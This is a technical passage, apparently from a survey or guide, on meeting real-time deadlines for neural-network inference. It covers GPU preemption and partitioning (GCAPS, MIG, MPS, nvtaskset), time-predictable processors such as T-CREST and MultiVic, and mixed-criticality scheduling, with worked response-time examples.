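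In two one-hour runs, no task missed more than 1.1% of its deadlines in any 100-second window. This is good evidence that the system can meet soft deadlines, but a target of at most 2% missed deadlines is not a hard guarantee. At ten jobs a second, it allows 20 late jobs in 100 seconds. All 20 could come in a row, leaving a robot without an on-time obstacle map for two seconds. The lane-keeping controller described earlier could tolerate only three consecutive misses.

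Ripple's estimates also come from past jobs, so they can be wrong when conditions change. The GPU copy from the previous section pushed the deadline-miss rates of all three tasks above 2%, and the allowances took up to 24 seconds to recover. When Ripple started with no record of the CPU tasks, two of them missed 2.4% and 2.8% of their deadlines during warm-up. Ripple also can't withdraw work that the GPU has already started.

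### Choosing a control

If two tasks interfere badly and no control reduces the interference enough, the engineer can prevent them from running at the same time. Khelassi and colleagues propose a table of how much the tasks in each pair slow each other, and a Linux feature that freezes one group of tasks while another runs. Keeping tasks apart works for any interference channel between them, but it wastes processor time and lengthens response times.

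| Interference channel | Control to try first | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cache space | Way partitioning, or page colouring if the address layout is known | More DRAM traffic from tasks with a smaller share |
| Miss-tracking slots, writeback buffer | Separate read and write budgets for each core | Short bursts within an interval |
| Cache bank | Running the tasks at different times | Lost processor time; budgets for each bank need new hardware |
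| Interconnect | Interconnect regulator, if the chip has one | Contention between cores that share a connection |
| DRAM bank | Bank partitioning, or total budgets below the guaranteed bandwidth | Shared queues and bus with partitioning; very low throughput with budgets |
| Memory-controller queue | Bandwidth budgets, or PREM for layers that compute much more than they load | Traffic from devices outside the scheme |
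| GPU traffic on a chip without counters | Ripple, for soft deadlines | Occasional misses and uncontrolled GPU programs |

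## Sharing a GPU between tasks with deadlines

Two networks on the same GPU compete for its arithmetic units as well as for memory. Limiting memory traffic does not determine which runs first. By default, NVIDIA's GPUs give every program an equal turn.

### Equal turns by default

Each program that uses the GPU has a context, which holds its memory mappings and other state. The driver keeps a run list of contexts with work waiting. The GPU runs each context on the list in turn for a fixed time slice, then starts again from the top. *GCAPS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this scheme on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, where a slice lasts about 1 ms.

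Linux uses a task's priority to choose which program gets a CPU core, but the driver ignores priority when it builds the run list. A braking network with the highest priority can therefore submit its work immediately and then get no more GPU time than a program that draws menus. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, lets a program prioritize some of its own kernels over others, but this does not affect other programs. The problem is hard to notice because NVIDIA's profiler does not show the context switches, so the kernels just appear to run longer.

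Suppose a braking network needs 10 ms of GPU time and has a 25 ms deadline. It becomes ready 2 ms after a low-priority mapping program has started a 30 ms kernel. The sketch shows three ways to share the GPU, with one character per millisecond:

```
                  0         10        20        30        40
no interruption   MMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMBBBBBBBBBB
equal slices      MMMBMBMBMBMBMBMBMBMBMBMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMM
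preemption        MMsBBBBBBBBBBsMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMM

M  mapping    B  braking    s  switching
```

If nothing can interrupt the mapping kernel, the braking network finishes 38 ms after it became ready, which is 13 ms late. If the two programs share the GPU in equal time slices, the network takes 20 ms, or 24 ms if switching adds 0.2 ms to each slice, so it just meets its deadline. A third busy program would raise the 24 ms to 36 ms. With preemption, the network takes 11 ms, however many low-priority programs are waiting.

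### Blocking, and splitting a network to reduce it

The response-time equation from the first section assumed that a higher-priority task can interrupt a lower-priority one at any moment. If it can't, the equation needs a blocking term B:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

B is the longest time a lower-priority task can hold the GPU without interruption. It counts only once, because the waiting task goes ahead of all lower-priority work as soon as the GPU is free.

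In this example, the three tasks from the first section run on a GPU. The 12 ms network has the lowest priority. It either runs as a whole or is split into four 3 ms segments, between which higher-priority tasks can run. The other two tasks run without interruption.

| GPU time (ms) | Period and deadline (ms) | Response time, network whole (ms) | Response time, four segments (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
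| 2 | 10 | 14 (late) | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 23 (late) | 10 |
| 12 | 50 | 28 | 28 |

After the split, the 2 ms task's longest wait is for the 5 ms task, so cutting the network into even shorter segments would not shorten that wait. If the 2 ms task used the GPU twice, with CPU work in between, it could wait 5 ms each time, which would make it miss its deadline.

The simplest place to split a network is between kernels. The program launches a group of kernels, waits for the GPU to finish them, and lets the scheduler choose what runs next. The GPU sits idle during each pause, so very short segments waste time. But splitting can also raise throughput. In tests of the DARIS scheduler, Babaei and Chantem recorded no late high-priority jobs when they divided networks into stages. When they scheduled whole networks instead, 5.5% of high-priority jobs were late and throughput fell by a third.

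Splitting work between kernels doesn't help if a single kernel runs too long, and dividing a kernel usually means rewriting it. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) proposes an accelerator that divides each large matrix multiplication into slices and runs urgent control requests between slices. The accelerator has written out its finished results by the end of each slice, so it has no partial work to save.

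### Exclusive access by lock

Programs can share a GPU by acquiring a lock before using it and releasing the lock afterwards. This prevents them from slowing each other on the GPU, and the locking rules limit how long a task can wait. But that limit includes the longest GPU segment of any lower-priority task, and a small network leaves much of the GPU idle while it holds the lock.

*Predictable GPU Sharing in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Ali, Tong and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol that reduces both problems by locking individual streaming multiprocessors (SMs) instead of the whole GPU. The protocol starts a kernel on however many SMs are free, without waiting for a fixed number, and holds back any kernel that would run past the end of the time reserved for its group of tasks. In the paper's experiments, this cut worst-case blocking by up to 50%.

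The analysis needs a worst-case execution time for every number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) a kernel might receive. For example, if each SM holds 1,024 threads, a kernel with 2,048 threads takes about twice as long on one SM as on two, and a third SM doesn't make it any faster. The kernel still can't be interrupted once it has started.

### Preemption with GCAPS

GCAPS makes the GPU follow task priorities by changing what is on the run list. Wang and colleagues added about 300 lines to NVIDIA's Jetson driver. The programmer marks the start and end of each stretch of GPU work with a one-line command, and the driver then does the following:

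1. When a real-time task starts GPU work, the driver compares its priority with that of the task now using the GPU.
2. If the new task is more urgent, the driver takes the other task off the run list and puts the new one on it. The interrupted task's commands and data stay in memory.
3. When the urgent task finishes, the driver puts the most urgent waiting task back on the list.
4. If no real-time task is waiting, all the remaining programs share the GPU in equal slices as before.

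The timing analysis divides each job into CPU segments and GPU segments. A GPU segment includes some CPU work, such as launching kernels. If a job checks continuously for the GPU's result instead of sleeping, it delays lower-priority tasks on the same CPU core, including those that never use the GPU.

For the highest-priority task, the bound is

R = C + G + 2nε + (n + 1)ε

where C is its CPU time, G its GPU time, n its number of GPU segments and ε the longest time for a run-list update. The third term covers the updates before and after each segment. The last covers waiting for updates that lower-priority tasks have already begun. If ε is 1 ms, the braking network needs at most 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 ms plus its CPU time. Lower-priority tasks also have to wait for every more urgent job that can arrive in the meantime, as in the ordinary response-time equation.

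Switching contexts takes far longer on a GPU than on a CPU, mainly because the GPU must save much larger registers. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 50 to 750 µs. On a Jetson Xavier NX and an Orin Nano, they measured more than 200 µs on average, and up to about 1 ms for a complete run-list update. GCAPS is therefore a poor fit for very short GPU work. For a network that needs 2 ms, the bound includes run-list updates that take twice as long as the network.

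Wang and colleagues compared GCAPS with other methods by generating 1,000 random task sets for each of many settings and counting how many were schedulable. GCAPS achieved up to 40% higher schedulability than earlier methods, even though the comparison included 1 ms of overhead for each GCAPS update and none for locks. When tasks did little GPU work relative to their CPU work, one of the locking methods and the default time slices did better than GCAPS.

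They also ran seven programs, two of them without deadlines, on the Xavier NX for 30 seconds. The table gives the longest response time they saw, followed by the computed bound, for programs that sleep while the GPU works.

| Task | CPU + GPU time (ms) | Default slices (ms) | GCAPS (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, highest priority | 1 + 10 | 45.3; 60 | 10.2; 16 |
| Matrix multiplication on the CPU | 67 + 0 | 71.8; 76 | 67.4; 75 |
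| Texture compression, lowest real-time priority | 2 + 16 | 86.6; 127.8 | 49.2; 79 |

No response time exceeded its bound, but the histogram task ran only about 300 times. Wang and colleagues measured the execution times and rounded them up. The bounds therefore show that the scheduling is sound if tasks never exceed those times, but the experiment could not establish that they never will.

A task's GPU work can have a different priority from its CPU work. In one example, a task with 10 ms of GPU work missed its deadline because it waited behind 80 ms of GPU work from a task with a slightly higher priority. Swapping the two tasks' GPU priorities made the whole task set schedulable.

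An earlier version of the paper, *Unleashing the Power of Preemptive Priority-based Scheduling for Real-Time GPU Tasks* (2024), includes a variant that needs no changes to programs. It checks every millisecond which tasks are running and reserves the GPU for the most urgent one. The GPU then sits idle while that task does CPU work.

### Dividing the GPU into partitions

Preemption and whole-GPU locks let only one program use the GPU at a time, and many networks are too small to fill it. Bakita and Anderson, in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, measured one pass of YOLOv2, an object detector, on a desktop GPU and found that it used 40% of the SMs on average. Partitioning lets several programs run at once on different SMs. The methods differ in what they separate:

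| Method | SMs | Cache and memory bandwidth | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Limits how many a program uses, but not which ones | Shared | A crash in one program can crash the others |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Fixed groups | Separate | Few sizes, and only on some GPUs |
| Green contexts | Reserved groups, at least 4 SMs on the Jetson Orin | Shared | No protection from memory interference |
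| nvtaskset | Chosen pairs | Shared, apart from caches inside each group of SMs | Same crash risk as MPS |

MPS puts several programs into a single run-list entry so that their kernels can run simultaneously, while each program keeps its own address space. Sharing an entry can reduce the programs' combined share of GPU time. For example, if three programs take equal turns, two of them together get two-thirds of the time, but if those two share an entry through MPS and the third keeps its own, they get only half.

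In the version of MPS that Bakita and Anderson tested, limiting the number of SMs each program can use can also leave half the GPU unused. They ran three programs, each allowed half of the SMs. The first had a light workload spread over one half of the GPU, and the second filled the other half, so the third had to share the first program's half. When the second program ended, the other two stayed where they were because each had already reached its SM limit. NVIDIA has since added fixed SM partitions to MPS in CUDA 13.1, which should prevent this.

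Bakita and Anderson's tool, nvtaskset, runs programs under MPS but adds to each kernel a list of the SM pairs it may use. It adds the list just before the kernel goes to the GPU, so neither the programs nor the driver needs changes. An engineer can resize a partition while a program is running, although kernels that have already started stay on their original SMs. In the experiment with three programs, choosing the SMs this way let the third program finish a quarter of a second sooner.

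A 2025 study compared MIG, MPS and nvtaskset on an A100. One program multiplied large matrices 1,000 times on 57% of the GPU while another kept the remaining 43% busy. The study could not use equal halves because MIG can only divide an A100 into sevenths. When the second program used memory heavily, MIG protected the first program best and nvtaskset came close, while MPS was only slightly better than no partitioning. When the second program mostly did arithmetic, the first program's average and maximum times were lowest with nvtaskset.

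MIG did worse in the arithmetic test because it disables part of the GPU. It left 9% of the SMs unusable on the A100 and between 6% and 15% on the H100, depending on the partition size. None of the methods measurably slowed kernel launches.

These tests used matrix multiplication because it was more sensitive to interference than the other synthetic programs tried. The tests did not include CPU programs competing with the GPU for the same DRAM, as can happen on a Jetson.

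MIG was available only on datacentre GPUs at the time, but NVIDIA brought it to the Jetson Thor in 2026. It divides that GPU into partitions of 12 and 8 SMs, each with its own cache and memory bandwidth. The CPU still shares the DRAM, so an engineer may also need to limit CPU memory traffic. In *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an early user reported that programs in the small partition hung at start-up if a language model was already running in the large one. NVIDIA's staff could not reproduce this with a different program. The user also had to reboot the board to turn MIG back on after turning it off. Robot developers should therefore test restarting each program while the other is running.

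### Testing isolation at the highest stable rate

A study that Martín and colleagues published in January 2026 tested whether a network could keep up its normal rate while copies of it ran on the same GPU. They used six image classifiers and first searched for the highest rate each could sustain alone:

1. Run the network 1,000 times and average the five slowest times. One divided by this average gives a starting rate.
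2. Run at that rate and raise it step by step until an inference does not finish before the next one is due.
3. Go back to the last rate without such a timeout and run three more batches of 1,000. If any inference times out, lower the rate and repeat.

ConvNeXt Base, a medium-sized network, reached 61 images per second on a whole A100 and 54 on a MIG partition with three-sevenths of the GPU. On the Orin Nano it reached 58 with the whole GPU and 35 with half of the SMs. The results from the two platforms are not comparable, because only the Jetson versions were optimized with TensorRT. The search leaves almost no spare time, so the test is sensitive to small delays. However, 3,000 runs without a timeout rule out only timeout rates above about 0.1%, so an occasional later timeout is not necessarily due to interference.

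In the main test, one copy of the network ran at its highest stable rate while a second copy sped up from one image per second to its maximum. On the A100, medium-sized networks had the most timeouts with default sharing, far fewer with MPS and almost none with MIG. The largest networks had some timeouts even with MIG once the second copy ran fast enough, so MIG's isolation is not perfect. The smallest networks rarely timed out with any method, probably because two copies together did not fill the GPU.

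With green contexts on the Orin Nano, timeouts were common for networks of every size, even though each copy had four of the eight SMs to itself. The cause appears to be power. When both partitions were busy, the board approached its 20 W limit and the GPU's clock repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum. At 35 images per second, ConvNeXt Base has 28.6 ms for each image, but at half the clock speed the same work could take up to 57 ms. Power is therefore also an interference channel, and it remains one even when each task has its own SMs.

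Martín and colleagues repeated the test on the AGX Orin, which has the same architecture but a 50 W limit. They again gave each copy four SMs and fixed the clock at the Nano's maximum of 1.02 GHz. Timeouts almost disappeared, even when the second copy ran faster than its own stable rate. But this board also has more memory bandwidth, and half of its 16 SMs were idle, so power may not explain the whole improvement.

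A test with four copies is more convincing because it used all 16 SMs. Three copies ran at their highest stable rate while the fourth sped up. The clock stayed steady. Green contexts clearly reduced timeouts for the largest network compared with default sharing, though MPS did about as well. An engineer who uses green contexts should therefore check that the locked clock speed holds when every partition is busy.

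Partitioning a GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) between tasks doesn't remove delays on the CPU. Sinha and colleagues ran ten loops of matrix multiplications on an RTX A6000, each on its own four SMs. The slowest run took 1.85 ms when a reserved CPU core launched the work for each loop, and 0.40 ms when the GPU started the work itself. Even when the GPU started the work, the slowest runs were longer with five loops than with one, which the researchers attribute to shared caches and memory.

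### Bounds and recent maxima

GCAPS and the SM-locking protocol both come with equations that give an upper bound on how long a task can wait. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, provide a similar bound for a single GPU task with many kernels. Controlling which kernels may run in parallel and adding dependencies between them reduced the worst-case total time by up to 32.8% compared with existing methods.

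On a commercial GPU, these bounds are only as reliable as the measured execution times they are based on, and those times must already include any delay from memory interference.

DARIS instead predicts that each stage will take as long as the longest of its last five runs. It uses these predictions to set intermediate deadlines and decide whether to accept another low-priority job. When Babaei and Chantem tested it on a desktop GPU with 50% more work than the GPU could handle, no high-priority jobs were late. With MPS, fewer than 7% of low-priority jobs were late, but this rose to 25% in the worst configuration, which also ran several networks within each MPS program. These percentages exclude jobs that DARIS refused to run. In a configuration with many late jobs, runs often took longer than predicted.

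DARIS also lets networks share SMs to keep the GPU busier. With ResNet-50, it processed 498 images per second with shared SMs and 374 with separate ones. Sharing suits soft deadlines, such as labelling objects on a display, but it brings back the interference that partitioning is meant to prevent. *Hummingbird* (2026) can interrupt work on NVIDIA GPUs within microseconds, far faster than GCAPS, but like DARIS it is designed for service targets and high GPU use. Fast preemption is useful for a braking network only if the engineer can also show how long the slowest interruption takes.

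## Choosing hardware designed for predictable timing

A project that has not yet chosen its chip may be able to avoid relying on measured execution times by choosing hardware designed to make worst-case execution times easier to calculate, though such hardware is somewhat slower on average.

### Four design rules

| Rule | Benefit for timing analysis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies data into scratchpads | Each access takes a known time | The compiler has to plan every transfer, and each piece of work has to fit |
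| Each core runs its instructions in order | A later instruction does not overtake an earlier one | The core often sits idle while an instruction waits |
| Cores share no hardware without fixed limits | One core's traffic can't slow another without limit | A busy core can't borrow another's idle memory |
| DRAM access follows a fixed schedule | The longest wait is known | Unused time slots go to waste, or the work can't adapt to the input |

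An ordinary in-order core can still have unpredictable timing, because fetching a new instruction can occupy the memory bus just before an older instruction needs it. A research core called SIC prevents this by sending memory requests in program order and not predicting branches. In *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines*, Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues (2025) proved that a cache hit on SIC can never make a program finish later than a miss would. They also found that a small delay can still grow. In one case, a fetch that took 2 cycles longer than a cache hit made the program finish 4 cycles later. SIC's designers had already proved a limit on this growth, which allows 15 cycles here, so the analysis remains safe but is less tight.

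### Loading one tile while computing another

A layer that doesn't fit in a scratchpad has to pass through it in tiles. A DMA engine, a circuit that copies data without occupying a core, can load the next tile during the computation, a technique called double buffering. For n tiles, each with load time L and compute time C, the layer takes

L + (n − 1) · max(L, C) + C

Dudzik, Kirschner and Becker (2026), in *Automated Deployment of Real-Time Tasks for Phased Execution on Scratchpad-Based Multicore Platforms*, give a formula for the load time on a four-core system they built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. They timed transfers of up to 32 kB and fitted a line that was never below a measurement: 2.15 µs plus 10.1 ns per byte. A tile of 16,000 bytes therefore takes 164 µs to load. Suppose the core needs at most 200 µs to process it. The sketch shows the first four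 tiles, with one character for every 20 µs:

```
DMA    1111111122222222..33333333..44444444............
core   ........1111111111222222222233333333334444444444
```

Eight tiles take 164 + 7 × 200 + 200 = 1,764 µs, compared with 2,912 µs if the core waits for each load. A core twice as fast would reduce the 1,764 µs only to 1,412 µs, because loading a tile would then take longer than computing it. Writing results back uses the same DMA engine, so if each tile produces 4,000 bytes of output, its load and write-back together take 206 µs, slightly more than its computation.

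As with PREM, fully connected layers gain little from overlapping computation with loading. At 128 multiplications per cycle and 100 MHz, a core would need only 1.25 µs to process a tile of 16,000 weights, so the overlap saves less than 1%.

### Turning a network into a timetable

Since an ordinary feed-forward network does the same work on every frame, a compiler can fix the time of every transfer in advance. Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker (2024), in *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor*, describe how:

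1. The compiler divides the network into subtasks small enough for the scratchpads.
2. It works backwards from the output to find which subtasks depend on each other, and puts those on the same core to avoid moving data.
3. A separate tool computes a WCET bound for each subtask, which runs entirely from local memory.
4. The compiler uses these bounds to set a start time for every subtask.
5. It schedules each transfer as early as possible, one at a time, allowing for the longest time the transfer could take.
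6. It writes the timetable into the program of a management core, which controls all the transfers.

The end of the timetable is then an upper bound on the whole network's execution time. In the example above, the core starts its first tile at 164 µs and another every 200 µs after that. If it finishes a tile in 150 µs, it waits 50 µs for the next start time, so finishing tiles early doesn't shorten the run.

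Kirschner and colleagues presented this as a concept and had not yet evaluated it. In 2026, Dudzik and colleagues built a tool that does something similar for ordinary control software. It reads the size of each task from the compiled program, builds the timetable and checks that every job has time to spare. They tried it on an aircraft flight-control benchmark whose eleven tasks ran on three cores while a fourth core managed the transfers.

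The management work also takes time. Before any data moved, handling a scheduled event took up to 24.9 µs and preparing a task load took up to 11.7 µs. If each tile in the example needed both, loading it would take 200 µs instead of 164 µs. These overheads are observed maximums, and the researchers also measured the tasks' execution times instead of computing bounds, so the trial shows that the mechanism works but does not provide a timing guarantee.

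### Allowing for DRAM

A timetable sets when a transfer starts, but the transfer's duration still depends on DRAM. DRAM cells lose their charge and need regular refreshing, which makes the data briefly unavailable. Standard DRAM receives a refresh command about every 7.8 µs, or every 3.9 µs at high temperatures. If each refresh blocks the memory for 350 ns, 14 refreshes can interrupt a transfer that would otherwise take 100 µs, adding 4.9 µs. At high temperatures, 29 refreshes can interrupt the same transfer, adding 10.2 µs. A timetable based on measurements at room temperature could therefore allow too little time for transfers in hot weather.

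The timing bound must also allow for row misses. Reading 16,000 bytes takes 250 separate accesses of 64 bytes. At the typical times given earlier (15 ns for an open row and 45 ns when the memory has to change rows), these take 3.8 µs if the right row is always open and 11.3 µs if it never is. With a single DMA engine and known addresses, the engineer can often rule out the second case. If a row holds 8 kB, 16,000 consecutive bytes touch at most three rows, so the accesses take about 3.8 µs even if all three rows are closed at first. This requires a memory controller that keeps the row open between accesses and serves no other traffic.

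### From precision-timed processors to Vicuna

Edwards and Lee argued in *The Case for the Precision Timed (PRET) Machine* (2007) that processors should control timing as exactly as they control results. An instruction set specifies what each instruction does, but not how long it takes. Edwards and Lee gave the example of an aircraft manufacturer that expects to build a plane for 50 years and has to stockpile enough identical chips to last that long, because even a slightly improved version might change the timing and require new certification.

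Edwards and Lee proposed scratchpads, timers accurate to one clock cycle, and a pipeline that takes each instruction from a different program thread. If four threads take turns, no instruction has to wait for the one before it in its own thread, but each thread gets only a quarter of the core's speed. A later design, FlexPRET, lets less critical threads use spare cycles, according to *Deterministic Memory Abstraction and Supporting Multicore System Architecture* (2017). Edwards and Lee left DRAM as an open problem, and later precision-timed (PRET) machines used a memory controller that gives each thread private banks.

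T-CREST, a European research project, extended predictable timing to several cores. It connects Patmos cores, the processors used for some of the static bounds described earlier, to each other and to DRAM. Schoeberl's *Design of a Time-predictable Multicore Processor* explains that each core may use the shared memory only in its own time slot. With four cores and 100 ns slots, a request that just misses its slot waits 400 ns for the next one and finishes 500 ns after it was made, whatever the other cores do.

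Critics object that unused slots are wasted, and that a round-robin scheme, which skips cores with no request, is usually faster. Schoeberl replies that a guarantee must assume all the other cores are waiting, so skipping does not improve the worst case. Fixed slots also come at regular intervals, so the compiler can schedule useful work between them. This argument is convincing when every core needs equal memory bandwidth, but less so for a neural network, where one core may need to load a large block of weights while the others compute. With 16 equal slots, that core gets only a sixteenth of the bandwidth.

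T-CREST ran a set of musical effects spread over several cores, and an avionics application whose worst-case bounds scaled better with the number of cores than on a LEON multicore processor. But Platzer (2022) notes in *Predictable and Performant Computer Architectures for Time-Critical Systems* that T-CREST's speed rose only logarithmically with the number of cores, meaning that each doubling of the core count adds about the same amount of speed.

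Vicuna adds a vector unit to a small in-order core. One vector instruction processes many numbers over several cycles, so the core fetches fewer instructions and can stay simple. Vicuna uses the same memory-ordering rule as SIC. Platzer and Puschner (2021) report that it peaks at more than 10 billion 8-bit operations per second on an FPGA. Platzer compared it with T-CREST on a Fourier transform, image alignment and encryption. Adding arithmetic hardware sped up Vicuna more than T-CREST on all three, although T-CREST was faster at encryption in the smaller configurations.

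Platzer lists 35 trillion operations per second for an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU, which is 3,500 times Vicuna's peak. Much of this gap comes from comparing a finished chip with an FPGA. A GPU design implemented on an FPGA reached only 3.2 billion operations per second. Vicuna also supports only 8-, 16- and 32-bit integers, so developers have to quantize their networks first.

Platzer argues that no delay can grow as it passes through Vicuna. There is some doubt about this, because delays did grow on SIC, Vicuna follows the same approach, and Rouizi and colleagues did not test Vicuna separately. The doubt matters less if the core runs from scratchpads instead of caches, because the growing delays on SIC began with cache misses.

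### MultiVic's results

MultiVic combines several Vicuna cores. Each worker core has one scratchpad for instructions and one for data, and can't access anything else. A management core and its DMA engine start every transfer between the scratchpads and DRAM. The scratchpads have two ports, so a transfer doesn't slow the worker using the same memory.

*MultiVic* compares four versions against a single large Vicuna core. All five have the same total multiplier width and 1 MB of data scratchpad, divided equally between the workers.

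| Worker cores | Vector register (bits) | Data scratchpad per core (kB) | Highest clock speed (MHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 149 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 512 | 168 |
| 4 | 512 | 256 | 169 |
| 8 | 256 | 128 | 168 |
| 16 | 128 | 64 | 118 |

The test multiplied two 1024×1024 matrices 100 times on each version. Each worker kept a block of one matrix in its scratchpad while the rows of the other passed through. The researchers ran every version at 100 MHz and counted clock cycles. Versions with more cores needed fewer cycles, mainly because each core has its own connection to fast memory. The median was 729 million cycles with eight cores and 548 million with sixteen, a reduction of 25%.

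At their highest clock speeds, however, the eight-core version takes 4.33 s and the sixteen-core version 4.65 s. Connecting 34 scratchpads to one DMA engine congested the FPGA's wiring and lowered the maximum clock speed. A purpose-built chip might not have this limit, but shorter vectors and more transfers would still reduce the benefit of adding cores.

Execution times varied very little between runs. The remaining variation came from DRAM and rose with the number of cores, because smaller blocks need more DRAM accesses. The low variation is good evidence that the scratchpads isolate the cores from each other, but it doesn't establish a bound on worst-case execution time. The test also started each computation as soon as the previous one finished, rather than at scheduled times.

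The benchmark also ran well below the hardware's peak speed. It requires 1.07 billion multiplications, and the eight-core version averaged about 1.5 per cycle, while the hardware can do 128 per cycle with 8-bit numbers or 32 with 32-bit numbers. Platzer had kept a single Vicuna core's multipliers more than 90% busy on large matrices, so the hand-written benchmark or its data transfers probably account for much of the shortfall.

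No version of MultiVic ran a whole neural network, because the compiler did not yet exist. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications per image, which would take about 16 seconds at the benchmark's rate. The KR260 board, whose accelerator also runs on an FPGA, took about 16 ms per pass, though without a guaranteed bound. Better software could narrow this thousandfold gap, but MultiVic is not yet suitable for a camera system with a 100 ms deadline.

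### Deterministic accelerators

Some commercial accelerators follow several of the same rules. A systolic array is a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours on every clock cycle. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) has a 256×256 grid running at 700 MHz. The 3×3 convolution from the roofline example, with 256 input and 256 output channels on a 56×56 map, needs nine passes over 3,136 positions, which take 28,224 cycles. Filling and emptying the grid adds about 510 cycles, for a total of 41 µs. This figure is exact for the grid, but it holds only if each block of weights arrives from DRAM before the pass that uses it.

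Platzer notes that specialized accelerators are usually easier to analyse than general processors, but that they run much more slowly, or not at all, on work they weren't designed for. If an accelerator passes an unsupported layer back to the CPU, the time bound must also include the time spent there.

Groq's tensor streaming processor goes further by keeping model weights in about 230 MB of on-chip memory. It has no caches, and the compiler assigns every instruction and data movement to a clock cycle. Because the weights are on chip, the schedule doesn't have to account for DRAM refresh, but model size is severely limited. The Qwen3-8B model discussed earlier reads 15.2 GB of weights per token at two bytes per weight, and storing them would take at least 67 of these chips.

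An FPGA can also hold a circuit built for a single network. If all the weights fit on the chip and the circuit never waits for outside data, each inference takes a fixed number of cycles. Kirschner and colleagues mention two tools that generate such circuits, hls4ml and FINN, but describe development as complex and slow. An FPGA that depends on DRAM loses this fixed timing, as in the KR260's feature-gathering step, which took far longer than expected from its cycle count.

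A vendor that calls its chip "deterministic" may mean only that the number of cycles between data arriving on the chip and the result leaving the arithmetic units is fixed. An engineer can check that property and use it in an analysis, but it doesn't cover delays on the host computer. The 98 ms stall in EfficientNet-B0 came from the CPU side, and an accelerator with a fixed schedule could wait just as long for a driver to start it. "Real-time" and "low latency" are even weaker claims, since they may describe an average.

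Google and Groq designed these two chips for data centres, and a fixed schedule alone does not qualify a chip for a car or an aircraft. T-CREST's avionics trial was research, as are Vicuna and MultiVic. In December 2025 Groq licensed its technology to NVIDIA and Groq's founder moved there, so a manufacturer planning a product for the next 20 years would also need a firm supply commitment. A fixed timetable can also make it harder to interrupt one network to run another, which researchers have studied on AMD's Versal AI Engines.

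### Questions for a chip vendor

1. Where does the quoted time start and end? Does it include the driver, copying the input and returning the result?
2. Is the figure a computed bound, an observed maximum or an average? What analysis or how many runs support it?
3. Which memories, connections and power limits does the accelerator share with other parts of the chip, and what limits their effect?
4. How much time does the schedule allow for DRAM refresh and row misses at the highest operating temperature?
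5. Which of the network's layers run on the CPU, and does any layer's execution time depend on the input?
6. What happens if data arrives late or the clock slows down? Does the hardware detect the overrun, and how quickly?
7. Can an assessor inspect the compiler's timetable and reproduce it from the same network and settings?
8. Which safety-critical products already use this exact chip and compiler version, and what timing evidence did their manufacturers need?
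9. How long will the vendor supply the same chip, and will it announce changes that could affect timing?

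## Scheduling tasks of different criticality

Reserving the worst-case time for every task on a shared chip leaves much of the chip idle, because most runs finish early. Mixed-criticality scheduling lets less critical tasks use this spare time until a critical task needs it.

### Several execution times for one task

*Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) introduced the model that most of this research uses. Vestal conjectured that the more certain engineers have to be that a task will not exceed its time limit, the larger the limit they set. For a low-criticality task, they might use the longest time seen in ordinary tests. For a more critical task, they might write tests that aim for the slowest path, and for the most critical code, they might count instruction cycles. Each task in the model therefore has several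 execution-time estimates, one for each level of assurance.

The engineer checks a task's deadline by solving the usual response-time equation, using each task's execution-time estimate for the criticality level of the task being checked. A braking network therefore has to meet its deadline even if all tasks take as long as their most cautious estimates, while a display has to do so only if they stay within less cautious ones.

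Vestal tried the method on data from three avionics systems, where the time budgets used for certification were on average 21%, 72% and 34% above the longest measured times. He calculated how far all execution times could grow before a task became unschedulable, and the new method raised this growth factor by 11%, 42% and 59%. In the second and third systems, nearly all of the gain came from also cutting long critical tasks into short time slices so that they could have higher priority. The projects had collected their data for other purposes, and Vestal had to decide himself which figure to use at each criticality level. He calls the results suggestive but not conclusive.

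### Stopping low-criticality work after an overrun

In Vestal's scheme, every task keeps running after an overrun. Baruah, Burns and Davis, in *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems*, added a mode change in 2011. Their scheme, adaptive mixed criticality (AMC), has two levels of criticality, and each high-criticality task has a lower and a higher execution-time estimate:

1. The system starts in normal mode and runs all tasks by priority.
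2. The operating system measures how long each job has executed. If a job reaches its lower estimate without finishing, the system switches to high mode.
3. In high mode, only high-criticality tasks run.
4. The system can return to normal mode once no high-criticality job is waiting.

The schedulability test has two parts. In normal mode, every task must meet its deadline with all tasks at their lower estimates, which gives the ordinary response time R_LO. A high-criticality task must also meet its deadline if the mode changes while it is running:

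R_HI = C_HI + Σ ⌈R_HI/Tⱼ⌉ · C_HI,ⱼ + Σ ⌈R_LO/Tₖ⌉ · C_LO,ₖ

Both sums cover higher-priority tasks: the first covers high-criticality tasks j, and the second covers low-criticality tasks k. The second sum contains R_LO instead of R_HI because a job still unfinished at R_LO must already have caused a mode change, so no low-criticality job can start after that.

Suppose a display task needs 3 ms every 10 ms and has the higher priority because its period is shorter. A braking network usually finishes within 4 ms but can take 15 ms, and its period and deadline are both 20 ms. In normal mode, the network's response time is 4 + 3 = 7 ms. If the network needs 15 ms and the display keeps running, the trial values are 15, 21 and 24 ms, so the network misses its deadline. With a mode change, the display can delay it only once:

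15 + ⌈7/10⌉ · 3 = 18 ms

```
                  0         10        20
no mode change    LLLHHHHHHHLLLHHHHHHHLLLH
mode change       LLLHHHHHHHHHHHHHHH
                         ^ overrun at 7 ms

L  display (low criticality)    H  braking network (high)
```

The cost is one display refresh, the one due to start at 10 ms.

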